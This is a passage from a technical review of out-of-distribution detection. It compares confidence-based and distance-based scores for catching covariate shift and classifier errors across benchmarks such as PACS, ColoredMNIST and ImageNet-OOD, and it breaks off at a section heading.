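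The benchmark gives decent evidence that the three newer scores did not improve on confidence for these images, but much weaker evidence that confidence is better than energy or ODIN. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found a similar result in domain generalization. Under equal conditions, none of the eight special training methods they tested improved average accuracy over ordinary training by more than one point.

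### More confident on cartoons than on photos

The AUROC of 0.416 on cartoons means that the classifier, which was trained on photos but no cartoons, is more confident about a random cartoon than a random photo about 58% of the time. The threshold that flags 5% of photos flags only 2.4% of cartoons.

All four scores fall below 0.5 on cartoons, so the problem isn't specific to softmax. Flipping the sign, so that high confidence becomes the warning, would raise the AUROC on cartoons to 0.584 but lower it on sketches to 0.248. To choose the right sign, a user would have to know in advance which kind of image was coming, and then wouldn't need a detector.

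Gokhale and colleagues don't comment on the cartoon results or report how many cartoons the classifier labels correctly, so it's unclear how bad the result is. If the classifier labels most cartoons correctly, its high confidence is reasonable, and the only problem is that confidence doesn't measure domain. If it gets many of them wrong, users receive wrong answers with unusually high confidence and no warning.

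Other experiments suggest that many of the labels are wrong. The ResNet-18 described earlier, also trained on PACS photos, correctly classified only 42% of the images from the other three domains. In DomainBed's tests, a larger network, trained each time on the three domains it wasn't tested on, scored 78% on cartoons, 79% on sketches and 98% on photos. Cartoons were about as hard as sketches, yet in the 2022 benchmark confidence is higher on cartoons than on photos and lower on sketches. The networks and training sets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives little reason to take high confidence on cartoons as a sign of accuracy.

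The PACS average of 0.611 also hides this result because it combines a fairly useful signal on sketches with a misleading one on cartoons. A classifier in use would be given one domain or the other.

### Is ColoredMNIST a covariate shift at all?

By the usual definition, it is not. Covariate shift requires the labelling rule $p(y|x)$ to stay the same, and in ColoredMNIST the rule changes with the domain. Take a red 7. Its shape suggests the label "high", which is right for 75% of high digits. In the +90 domain red also suggests "high", and combining the two clues gives

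$$p(\text{high} \mid \text{red 7}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1} = 0.96.$$

In the -90 domain, the 0.9 and 0.1 swap, so the probability falls to 0.25. The same image would usually be "high" in one domain and "low" in the other.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz single out ColoredMNIST for this reason, writing that in their other datasets the domain changes the images but probably not the mapping from image to label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, built a separate version of ColoredMNIST that satisfies the definition of covariate shift, because the original doesn't. Gokhale and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the classes stay the same and the distribution of images change. ColoredMNIST meets this definition, since the mix of red and green among high digits differs between domains.

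Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a way to measure the difference. They consider features that have no bearing on the true class, such as colour or drawing style, and call their distribution $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in testing. Diversity shift counts feature values that occur in only one of the two:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)| \, dz.$$

Correlation shift counts values that occur in both but go with different labels:

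$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\, q(z)} \sum_y |p(y|z) - q(y|z)| \, dz.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of unshared values and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of shared ones. Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. For colour in ColoredMNIST, half of the images are red in every domain, so diversity shift is 0. Correlation shift is 0.1 between the +90 and +80 domains, and 0.8 between +90 and -90. Ye and colleagues estimated both measures on real datasets and found that diversity shift dominates in PACS and OfficeHome, while correlation shift dominates in ColoredMNIST. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, so ColoredMNIST is the only one of the three where a different kind of shift dominates.

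A sketch looks unlike any photo, but a red 7 looks the same whichever ColoredMNIST domain it came from. The domains differ only in how often each combination of colour and digit appears, which limits how well any score computed from one image at a time can separate them.

To see the limit, call an image "matching" if its colour is the one that usually goes with its digit in the training domain, such as a red 7 or a green 2. After allowing for the wrong labels, 70% of images match in +90, 65% in +80 and 30% in -90. Whether an image matches is the only clue to its domain, assuming that the handwriting is alike everywhere. Ye and colleagues prove that a network trained to tell two domains apart, on equal numbers of images from each, cannot have an accuracy above

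$$\frac{1}{2} \int \max\{p(x), q(x)\} \, dx.$$

This is $\frac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.35) = 0.525$ for +90 against +80, and $\frac{1}{2}(0.70 + 0.70) = 0.70$ for +90 against -90. The best possible AUROC from a single yes-or-no clue has the same two values, if ties count as half.

MSP had an AUROC of 0.523 on +80, almost at the limit, and 0.665 on -90, not far below it. It does well because a classifier that has learned the +90 domain properly should have a confidence of 0.96 on matching images and 0.75 on the others, and a detector needs that difference. On +80 all four scores are within 0.004 of the limit, so that domain can't be used to tell which is better. Treating an AUROC of 0.52 there as a failure of the scores, or as evidence about changes of style, would be misleading.

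The -90 domain is a more serious case because a classifier that has learned to follow colour, the best strategy in the training domain, would be right on only 10% of its images. A warning would be very useful here, but no score computed from one image at a time could have an AUROC much above 0.70.

### What the comparison left out

Without ColoredMNIST, the evidence comes from two classifiers and six new domains. Gokhale and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. DomainBed, whose training protocol they followed, repeats the whole study three times with new data splits and new starting weights, and gives a standard error for every result. For ordinary training on PACS, that standard error was 1.3 points of accuracy on cartoons and 0.9 on sketches. These errors are for accuracy rather than AUROC, and the gap between two scores computed from the same classifier may vary less than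 either score. Still, a difference of 0.0006 is too small to show which score would do better after retraining, and the same may be true of ODIN's deficit of 0.013 on PACS. GradNorm's deficit of 0.051 is more likely to remain.

The paper also didn't test any distance-based detectors. Mahalanobis distance had been available since 2018, and its need for the training images is no reason to exclude it, since DIS needs them too. The omission is significant because there is reason to think the features contain information about the domain that confidence loses. In the original PACS study, Li and colleagues plotted the features of a standard network and found the four domains far better separated than those of VLCS, an older dataset made up entirely of photographs. An AUROC of 0.6 from confidence therefore doesn't mean that the network's features for the new images are similar to those for the training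 images.

The experiments also used only one training domain per dataset and, for the two object datasets, one small network. A classifier trained on sketches and tested on photos might behave differently. In the new-class tests described earlier, energy beat MSP on a ResNet-50 but lost to it on a vision transformer, so a ranking from one ResNet-18 may not hold for other networks. The ImageNet-OOD study by Yang and colleagues found that energy and ViM react more strongly to covariate shift than MSP does, which suggests the opposite of the 2022 results.

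The training protocol may have made unseen domains harder to detect. DomainBed randomly alters the colours of its training images, except those of digits, and turns 10% of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as removing features, because the network learns to ignore whatever varies. If Gokhale and colleagues kept this step, their classifiers learned to ignore some of the style differences that the detectors needed to find, which would help accuracy on new domains but hurt detection. The paper doesn't test this, though training the same network with and without the colour changes would.

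Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that datasets like these reflect realistic problems. They point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons could most easily collect and label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as better tests. Such shifts can be much harder for a person to see than the change from photos to cartoons, but they aren't necessarily harder for a detector. Ye and colleagues note that a neural network may still easily pick up shifts that people can't perceive.

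## When does a new domain lower a classifier's confidence?

The network that Gokhale and colleagues trained on photos was less confident on sketches than on photos, but more confident on cartoons. Sketches and cartoons both look very different from photos, so confidence depends on the direction of a shift as well as its size. Confidence falls when a new style moves an image's features towards the boundary between two classes. If the features move elsewhere, confidence can stay the same or rise, and a distance score may be the only score that reveals the shift.

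### An example with two features

Suppose a network describes each image with two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and knows two classes, cat and dog. Cat photos cluster around the point (2, 0) and dog photos around (−2, 0). The last layer computes two logits whose difference, cat minus dog, is $2z_1$. The decision boundary is the line $z_1 = 0$, where the logits are equal, and the confidence is

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|z_1|}}.$$

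The table shows where pictures of cats in various new styles might land, with the ordinary straight-line distance to the nearer class mean.

| Features | Movement from the cat mean | MSP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | none | 0.98 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | towards the dogs | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| (2, 3) | sideways | 0.98 | 3 |
| (0.5, 3) | towards the dogs and sideways | 0.73 | 3.4 |
| (4, 0) | away from the dogs | 0.9997 | 2 |

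The image at (2, 3) lies twice as far from the cat photos as the one at (0.5, 0), yet the network is as confident on it as on a typical cat photo. The formula doesn't contain $z_2$, so moving along $z_2$ doesn't change the confidence. At (4, 0) the new style exaggerates the feature that separates cats from dogs, and the network is more confident than it was on photos. MSP would therefore rank that image as more familiar than the average cat photo.

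Real networks have the same property because their last layer is linear. The softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and with $N$ classes those differences depend on at most $N - 1$ directions in feature space. A ResNet-18 trained on the seven classes of PACS has 512 features, so the features can move in at least 506 directions without changing any probability. A style that moves the features only in those directions doesn't change MSP.

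### Faces, book reviews and X-rays

Park and colleagues tested how this works on real data. They picked an attribute that varies gradually, trained a classifier on examples with one value of it, and measured how well each score separated those examples from ones with other values. The classes stayed the same, so the study measures detection of covariate shift of a controlled size.

Park and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to label faces as male or female. The familiar images were 1,282 faces of 26-year-olds, and the shifted groups ranged from age 25 down to age 1. A small language model classified Amazon book reviews as positive or negative, with 24,000 reviews from 2005 as the familiar data and reviews from each later year up to 2014 as the shifted data. Another ResNet-18 predicted a child's sex from an X-ray of the left hand. Its familiar data were 3,000 unaltered X-rays, and the researchers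 made the shifted ones by multiplying the brightness by factors from 0 to 4.5.

The table gives AUROC, averaged over five training runs, for some of the groups.

| Shifted group | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces aged 19–20 | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| Faces aged 9–11 | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.560 |
| Faces aged 1 | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.907 | 0.512 |
| Reviews from 2010 | 0.481 | 0.479 | 0.487 | 0.540 |
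| Reviews from 2014 | 0.389 | 0.388 | 0.437 | 0.768 |
| X-rays, brightness × 0.8 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.489 | 0.533 |
| X-rays, brightness × 2 | 0.625 | 0.618 | 0.871 | 0.858 |
| X-rays, brightness × 4 | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.996 | 0.977 |

On faces, MSP improves steadily as the people get younger, while Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing even on one-year-olds. On reviews, Mahalanobis distance does better than MSP, reaching 0.768 for 2014, while MSP drops well below 0.5, as it did on the PACS cartoons. On X-rays, every score works once the brightness has changed enough, though MSP and energy need a much larger change than ODIN and Mahalanobis distance do.

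To find out why, Park and colleagues plotted the features of each group along the directions in which they vary most. The younger faces shifted into the gap between the male and female clusters, though most still overlapped one of them. The later reviews moved away from both the training reviews and the decision boundary, and the classifier's confidence rose from year to year. The brightened X-rays moved between the classes and towards the outer edge of the training data, so both kinds of score could detect them.

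A new domain can make a classifier more confident, as the reviews show. Over the years, reviews got shorter, and a larger share of their words strongly indicated a positive or negative opinion. A 2014 review therefore gave the classifier more concentrated evidence than its training reviews had, much like the image at (4, 0). Cartoons might do something similar by exaggerating the features that identify an animal, but nobody has tested that on the PACS classifier.

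Mahalanobis distance failed on faces because the two classes lay close together in feature space. In the cat and dog example, an image halfway between the means is 2 away from each. If the means were at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the logit difference were $4z_1$, the confidence would still be 0.98 at each mean and 0.5 at the midpoint, but the midpoint would be only 1 away from each mean. Ordinary training favors a wide gap between logits, which a network can produce without moving the classes far apart in feature space. When the classes are close, an image that leaves one cluster soon gets near the other, so its distance to the nearest mean stays small.

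Plots of two or three directions can mislead, so a training experiment by Park and colleagues is better evidence for this explanation. They added one term to the training objective that pushes the class means apart and another that makes the network spread its information over many uncorrelated features. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on one-year-olds rose from 0.512 to 0.903, while accuracy on 26-year-olds fell only from 94.6% to 94.1%. On the 2014 reviews, where Mahalanobis distance already worked, the AUROC hardly changed. Pushing the means apart without the second term gave an AUROC of only 0.581 on one-year-olds, because the network then confined its features to very few directions. This method requires retraining, so it doesn't help someone who has to use a classifier as it is.

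The energy score stays within 0.04 of MSP in every group. Park and colleagues expected the two to behave alike because both depend on the logits, and the link is especially close when a classifier has only two classes, as these do. Training pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts, so their sum tends to change little. When the sum is constant, the energy score, like MSP, depends only on the gap between the logits, so the two scores rank images identically.

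ODIN's results are harder to explain. With only two classes, temperature can't change how images rank by confidence, so ODIN's lead over MSP on one-year-olds and X-rays must come from its small change to the pixels, or from rounding when confidences are extremely close to 1. The pixel change had no visible effect on ColoredMNIST.

### Shifts that neither score detects

Park and colleagues conclude that a shift can bring images near the boundary, far from the training data, or both. They leave out images that are far from the boundary and in the middle of the training data, reasoning that such images haven't shifted. The features of these images haven't shifted, but the images themselves may have. A network that completely ignores drawing style would map a pencil sketch of a horse to the same features as a photo of a horse. No score computed from those features could show that the sketch came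 from a domain absent from training.

Small shifts can be hard to detect. For faces aged 21 to 25, MSP, energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance all have AUROCs below 0.55 after ordinary training, presumably because the features hardly move. The information that the features retain also depends on the task the network learned. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compares classifiers trained for four tasks on fetal ultrasound images. When image quality changed strongly, the classifier trained to recognize the scanner separated the shifted images best, by a wide margin. A classifier trained on anatomy has less need to retain information about image quality.

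Distance can also miss a shift that is present in the features. Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the spread of the training data in that direction. Suppose the cat photos in the example have a standard deviation of 1 along $z_1$ and 3 along $z_2$. The image at (2, 3) is then 1 unit away and the image at (0.5, 0) is 1.5 units away, so the image that was farther away is now closer.

Anthony and colleagues found this effect in the skin-lesion classifier described earlier. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like the reddish lesions. To rule out other differences between the images, they recoloured the colour charts in some of the pictures, turning red charts black and green ones the colour of a lesion. They attribute the effect to colour changes moving the features in directions where training images already vary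 a lot, which the distance formula discounts. Removing those directions reduced the effect for several distance-based detectors. Across 40 detectors, the distance-based ones lost more performance than the confidence-based ones when the colour was unlike the lesion's. The skin images show familiar classes, so the results on them concern covariate shift, although some of the study's other benchmarks contain new defects in factory parts.

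Choosing better feature directions in advance is difficult. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average by keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and directions that suited one set of images made detection worse on others. They tested on new classes, though the difficulty should be the same for new styles.

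### A larger comparison on ImageNet

Park and colleagues worked with small networks and only two classes. Mondal and colleagues tested covariate shift detection at a much larger scale than the 2022 benchmark. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using shifted images that mostly keep ImageNet's classes. Three of their eight test sets are most relevant here. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet's classes, ImageNet-C contains photographs with corruptions such as noise, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs meant to resemble the original. The last column gives the average over all eight sets.

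| Score | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.805 | 0.785 | 0.585 | 0.680 |
| Maximum logit | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 0.692 |
| Energy | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.586 | 0.690 |
| ODIN | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.576 | 0.676 |
| GradNorm | 0.697 | 0.801 | 0.544 | 0.652 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.698 | 0.691 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
| kNN | 0.876 | 0.850 | 0.564 | 0.681 |
| ViM | 0.879 | 0.849 | 0.573 | 0.698 |

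On artistic images, the closest match to the sketches and cartoons of PACS, MSP ranks 15th of the 21 detectors. Energy leads it by 0.065, far more than MSP ever led energy in the 2022 benchmark. This agrees with the ImageNet-OOD result described earlier.

A likely reason is that ImageNet has many classes that are easy to confuse, such as similar dog breeds. An ordinary photo of one breed can produce two large logits, like image A in the earlier example, and MSP is then low even though nothing has shifted. Li and colleagues note more generally that familiar images can be inherently ambiguous. Energy avoids the problem because it stays high when any logit is large. The problem is smaller on PACS, whose seven classes are hard to mix up. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because MSP also outperformed energy on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes. The two benchmarks also differ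 in network and training data, and no one has varied these factors one at a time.

kNN and Mahalanobis distance use features from the same network, yet their AUROCs on ImageNet-R are 0.876 and 0.698. Whether distance works therefore depends heavily on how one measures it. Even the figure for Mahalanobis distance is unsettled, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) puts it between 0.85 and 0.87 on ImageNet-R.

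On ImageNet-V2, no detector reaches 0.59. Its photos differ from the training images only in the details of how people collected them, so there may be little shift for any score to detect.

The overall ranking is less informative than the separate columns because its average includes two sets of adversarial images, two sets of generated images and one set of images with several labels, none of which is a change of domain in the ordinary sense. It places TempScale, which is MSP with an adjusted temperature, first at 0.717 and MSP tenth. Much of TempScale's lead comes from one set of generated images, on which it scores 0.616 and MSP 0.414. Mondal and colleagues don't comment on this gain, which is surprisingly large for temperature alone, especially as ODIN also uses a temperature and scores only 0.443 on the same images.

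### Grading images by how far they have shifted

Some tests that were mainly about new classes have also covered covariate shift. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced IS-OOD, a benchmark that grades images by degree of shift instead of only labeling them in or out of distribution. They split the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, into a half that represents an image's subject and a half that represents its style. For each image in ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the 1,000-class ImageNet, they measured the distance to nearby ImageNet images in each half. This gave eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift.

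Most of these images belong to classes outside the 1,000, so the benchmark mainly measures new-class detection, but it can still show how a change of style affects a score. Long and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged the AUROC over the semantic levels and fitted a straight line to how it changed across the covariate levels.

On the real images, more covariate shift made detection worse. The AUROC of both MSP and Mahalanobis distance fell by about 0.02 per level, or roughly 0.14 from the lowest level to the highest. Long and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style, and that mild ones make it harder for the network to recognize the subject. They then generated images in 51 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and papercut, with 5,000 images for each combination of levels. On the generated images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance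 rose by about 0.03 per level, or 0.20 over the whole range, and that of kNN rose by about 0.12 over the range. MSP gained less than 0.02 in total. Strong styles thus increased the images' distance from the training data but left average confidence almost unchanged.

This is indirect evidence for the geometric explanation, with two weaknesses. Generated images have patterns of their own that a detector may pick up, and CLIP separates subject from style imperfectly. Long and colleagues count a strong reaction to style as a fault because they want to detect new classes, but that reaction is desirable when detecting covariate shift.

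GradNorm did worse on the generated images than on the real ones, probably because each generated image came from a prompt that named one class and so usually shows a single object. Ordinary photos often contain several objects, which spreads the probabilities over more classes. A plain picture of one object can therefore produce a more confident prediction than a typical training photo. This may partly explain the low AUROC of 0.553 for the product pictures in OfficeHome, which show objects without a background.

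### Confidence scores on tissue images

The worst failure of confidence comes from medical images, but it involves new classes. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) used CLIP without retraining it and tested nine detectors on photographs and on microscope images of tissue. The tissue test treated five tissue types as known and three others as new.

With ordinary photographs as the familiar data, MSP had AUROCs from 0.879 to 0.946 on four sets of unfamiliar images, and energy scored 0.985 or above. On the main tissue set, MSP fell to 0.299 and energy to 0.436, so both tended to rate the new tissue types as more familiar than the known ones. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.796. The paper describes the classifier behind MSP both as a layer trained on the known tissue types and as a direct comparison of images with class names. These descriptions are incompatible, so it isn't clear how much the network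 had learned about tissue.

The collapse was also specific to the smallest CLIP model. On the same tissue images, MSP scored 0.493 with a larger version, and 0.653 and 0.566 with two related networks, SigLIP and SigLIP2. These results are poor, but they are not such clear reversals. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.796 and 0.863 with all four networks, so the evidence for its advantage on tissue is stronger than the evidence that confidence inverts. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, also found that detectors using features substantially outperformed those using the classifier's output.

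Wisell and Sekeh also test on a second tissue set with different scanners and staining, which they call a covariate shift. The detector again has to find new tissue types, and both the known and the new types come from the other scanners. The test therefore measures how well new-class detection works under a covariate shift, not whether a score can detect the shift. MSP scored 0.349 and Mahalanobis distance 0.708.

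One proposed method chooses detectors using a small labelled sample from the place of use. A detector with AUROC $A$ on that sample gets the weight $\max(0, 2A - 1)$, so one that performs at chance or below gets no weight. On the main tissue set, this raised the AUROC of the nine detectors combined from 0.686 to 0.787, and 50 labelled examples were enough to exclude detectors with reversed scores. The full system uses three language models to decide which detectors to run, but picking detectors at random with the same weights worked equally well. The sample must contain both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a user would need examples of the new domain before the method could detect covariate shift.

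### When confidence leads, ties or fails

The case for using confidence to detect shift is strongest when a new domain makes the known classes hard to tell apart and those classes already lie close together in feature space. Of the experiments here, only the one on faces demonstrates both conditions, and its classifier had just two classes. The PACS sketches fit the first condition, and MSP was the best of the four scores tested on them. But none of the four was a distance score, so this result doesn't show that confidence was the best available signal.

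Ties have two causes. With two classes, MSP and energy tend to rank images alike for mathematical reasons, whatever the shift. When the shift is very small, all the scores end up near 0.5 because the features have hardly changed, so a tie there is no evidence about which score is better.

Confidence fails to reveal a new domain when the domain moves images in directions that the last layer ignores, or makes the evidence for a class stronger than it was in training. The book reviews are the clearest example. On ImageNet's artistic images, MSP still works moderately well, but energy, kNN and ViM work better, so there is little reason to rely on MSP alone to detect a new style with a many-class classifier.

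It is unclear why the classifier tends to be more confident on the PACS cartoons than on the photos. If the cartoons' features lie far from those of the photos, a distance score should still separate the two. If they lie among the photos' features, no score computed from that layer will help. Computing kNN distances on the features of the classifier from 2022 would show which is true, without any new training.

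## Why is confidence hard to beat at catching wrong predictions?

A detector that reacts strongly to a new style can be worse at detecting failures because it also flags images that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 photos and 60 of 100 sketches correctly, and a perfect covariate shift detector gives every photo a score of 1 and every sketch a score of 0. The AUROC for failure detection compares each of the 155 correctly labelled images with each of the 45 errors, and is the fraction of these 6,975 pairs in which the correctly labelled image scores higher, with ties counting as half. A correctly labelled photo scores higher than a wrongly labelled sketch in 3,800 pairs. In another 2,875 pairs, both images come from the same domain and tie. The AUROC is therefore 5,237.5/6,975, or 0.75.

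A perfect failure detector would do no better at separating these photos from these sketches. If it scored every correct label 1 and every error 0, its AUROC would be only 0.675. The low AUROCs of confidence in the 2022 benchmark are therefore not evidence that it was bad at catching errors.

### Why probability is the right score for errors

There is a theoretical reason to expect confidence to do well here. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, set out a classic rule for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs $\varepsilon$. The chance that the best available label is wrong is $1 - \max_k p(k|x)$, so the classifier should answer only when

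$$\max_k p(k|x) > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

MSP is the network's estimate of the probability that its prediction is correct. If these estimates were exact, no other score computed from the image could rank errors better. Another score can do better only where the network's estimates rank images in the wrong order. Distance from the training data is not directly linked to error in this way, so it helps only to the extent that the network tends to mislabel distant images.

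Badly inflated confidence estimates can still rank images correctly by how likely the classifier is to be right. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated two classifiers that give identical labels. The first classifier's confidence equals its true chance of being right. The second's is 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance, so it is never below 0.9. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first classifier and 0.45 for the second, but both had an AUROC of 0.82 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

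### Separating new classes from new styles

Researchers need images of new classes in a familiar style to find out what OOD detectors respond to. Earlier test sets often didn't provide them. ImageNet-O, for example, includes "pastry dough" as a new class although ImageNet already has a class for dough, and test sets from other sources change the style as well as the classes.

For ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K, which also supplied ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so both sets of images went through the same collection process. They removed the 1,000 classes and every broader or narrower category in the same hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all organisms, since the hierarchy does not link "herbivore" to "cattle" even though herbivore pictures show cattle. To avoid cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles,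 they dropped classes that the network might have learned as part of a broader group. They then spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart by eye, excluding violas, for example, because they look like violins, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures.

The resulting set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Without the organisms, it cannot test whether a detector notices a new species. For covariate shift, Yang and colleagues used the corrupted photos of ImageNet-C, the artistic images of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

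### How strongly the detectors react to style

A drawing may be easier to detect than a new class simply because it looks less like the training images. To control for this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on a different image collection. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance, then used a ResNet-50's scores to compute each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet images.

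All detectors did better on more distant images. But at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected artistic images of familiar classes more easily than ordinary photos of new classes. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before it computes the energy score. Yang and colleagues fitted a line to each dataset's results. For energy, the intercept lay between 0.85 and 0.874 for ImageNet-R and between 0.755 and 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the two intervals overlapped. The comparison depends on the second network giving fair weight to style and subject, which is hard to check, but it is better than comparing the two datasets without a control.

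A photo of an ostrich shows the same problem. The ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with a confidence near 100%, and all four scores ranked it above 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the picture, the label stayed correct and the confidence fell only to 98%, which still ranked the photo above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The energy score now ranked it above 83.7% of them, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. Anyone using ViM to catch mistakes would come close to rejecting a correct answer because of a zoom. One chosen photo proves little, but the larger tests show the same pattern.

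Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar to them than any other, and every AUROC should be about 0.5. This was true on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated severely blurred photos as less familiar than clean ones and severely noisy photos as more familiar. They also tended to rate ImageNet-R images as more familiar than photos. Blur and noise probably change the size of the numbers a network computes from an image, even without training.

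This is a clear failure for new-class detection, but it is less serious for covariate shift detection, because a detector can be useful without understanding the subject of the image. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that a simple probability model of low-level image features could detect covariate shift almost perfectly. But a score that rates noisy photos as more familiar than clean ones would be no use for detecting noise.

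### Results over 13 networks

Yang and colleagues then compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs. For new-class detection, the detector has to rank images of familiar classes, in any style, above the new classes of ImageNet-OOD. For failure detection, it has to rank images the classifier labels correctly above both the familiar-class images it labels wrongly and all of ImageNet-OOD.

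| Score | New classes, known images from ImageNet | New classes, known images from ImageNet-R | Failures, ImageNet | Failures, ImageNet-C | Failures, ImageNet-R | Failures, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 | 0.808 | 0.761 | 0.768 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 | 0.769 | 0.689 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.831 | 0.755 | 0.664 | 0.709 |
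| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.659 | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.510 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 | 0.707 | 0.671 | 0.647 |
| kNN | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.472 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.807 | 0.363 | 0.848 | 0.735 | 0.715 | 0.726 |
| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.717 | 0.704 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.350 | 0.657 | 0.602 | 0.479 | 0.559 |

Max-Cosine measures how closely the direction of the feature vector matches the weights of the best-fitting class. ASH-B is related to ASH-S and sets all features left after pruning to the same value.

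MSP does best on every failure test, beating energy by 0.038 on ordinary ImageNet photos and by 0.097 on ImageNet-R. The second column shows how much style matters. When the familiar images are artistic, every score falls below 0.5, so all nine tend to rate a painting of a familiar class as stranger than a photo of a new class, though MSP does so least.

The advances in new-class detection nearly vanish on ordinary photos. ASH-B beats MSP by 0.055 on OpenImage-O, an older set of new classes from a different source, but does worse by 0.003 on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the earlier gains must have come from differences in image style, although the two sets also contain different classes.

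In the failure figures, all 31,807 ImageNet-OOD images count as errors, so a score that confuses paintings with new classes does worse even if it ranks right and wrong labels on paintings quite well. kNN's low figures may also reflect its setup, because the same method had an AUROC of 0.826 for new classes on ImageNet in the comparison by Mondal and colleagues.

A more practical comparison sets each threshold so that the detector rejects 75% of the new-class images, then counts how many correctly labelled images it also rejects. On ordinary ImageNet photos, MSP rejects 18% of the correctly labelled images, energy 19%, ViM 22% and kNN 58%. On ImageNet-R the figures are 42%, 61%, 69% and 83%, in the same order. On the corrupted photos of ImageNet-C, MSP rejects 54% and ViM 85%. ViM therefore rejects only slightly more correctly labelled images than MSP on ordinary photos, but it rejects most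 of them once the style changes.

### Why the maximum logit gains on one task and loses on the other

On ordinary photos, the maximum logit scores higher than MSP at new-class detection (0.805 vs. 0.798) but lower at failure detection (0.841 vs. 0.869). This is odd because both tests use the same new-class images and count them as negatives. Yang and colleagues explained the difference by splitting the familiar images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

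| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct familiar images against new classes | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| Wrongly labelled familiar images against new classes | 0.547 | 0.618 | 0.624 |
| Correct against wrongly labelled familiar images | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.762 |

The AUROC for new-class detection is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy $a$:

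$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

At an accuracy of 76%, about right for a standard ResNet-50, MSP gets 0.76 × 0.869 + 0.24 × 0.547 = 0.792, and the maximum logit gets 0.76 × 0.863 + 0.24 × 0.618 = 0.804. The maximum logit loses 0.005 on images the classifier labels correctly and gains 0.017 on those it mislabels, so all of its advantage comes from accepting more mislabelled photos.

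Image A from the earlier example, with two large logits that might belong to similar dog breeds, could be such a photo. MSP gives it a low score, but the maximum logit does not. The low score is a mistake for new-class detection but sensible for failure detection, because a classifier often picks the wrong breed when two breeds have similar logits.

### Failures under many kinds of shift

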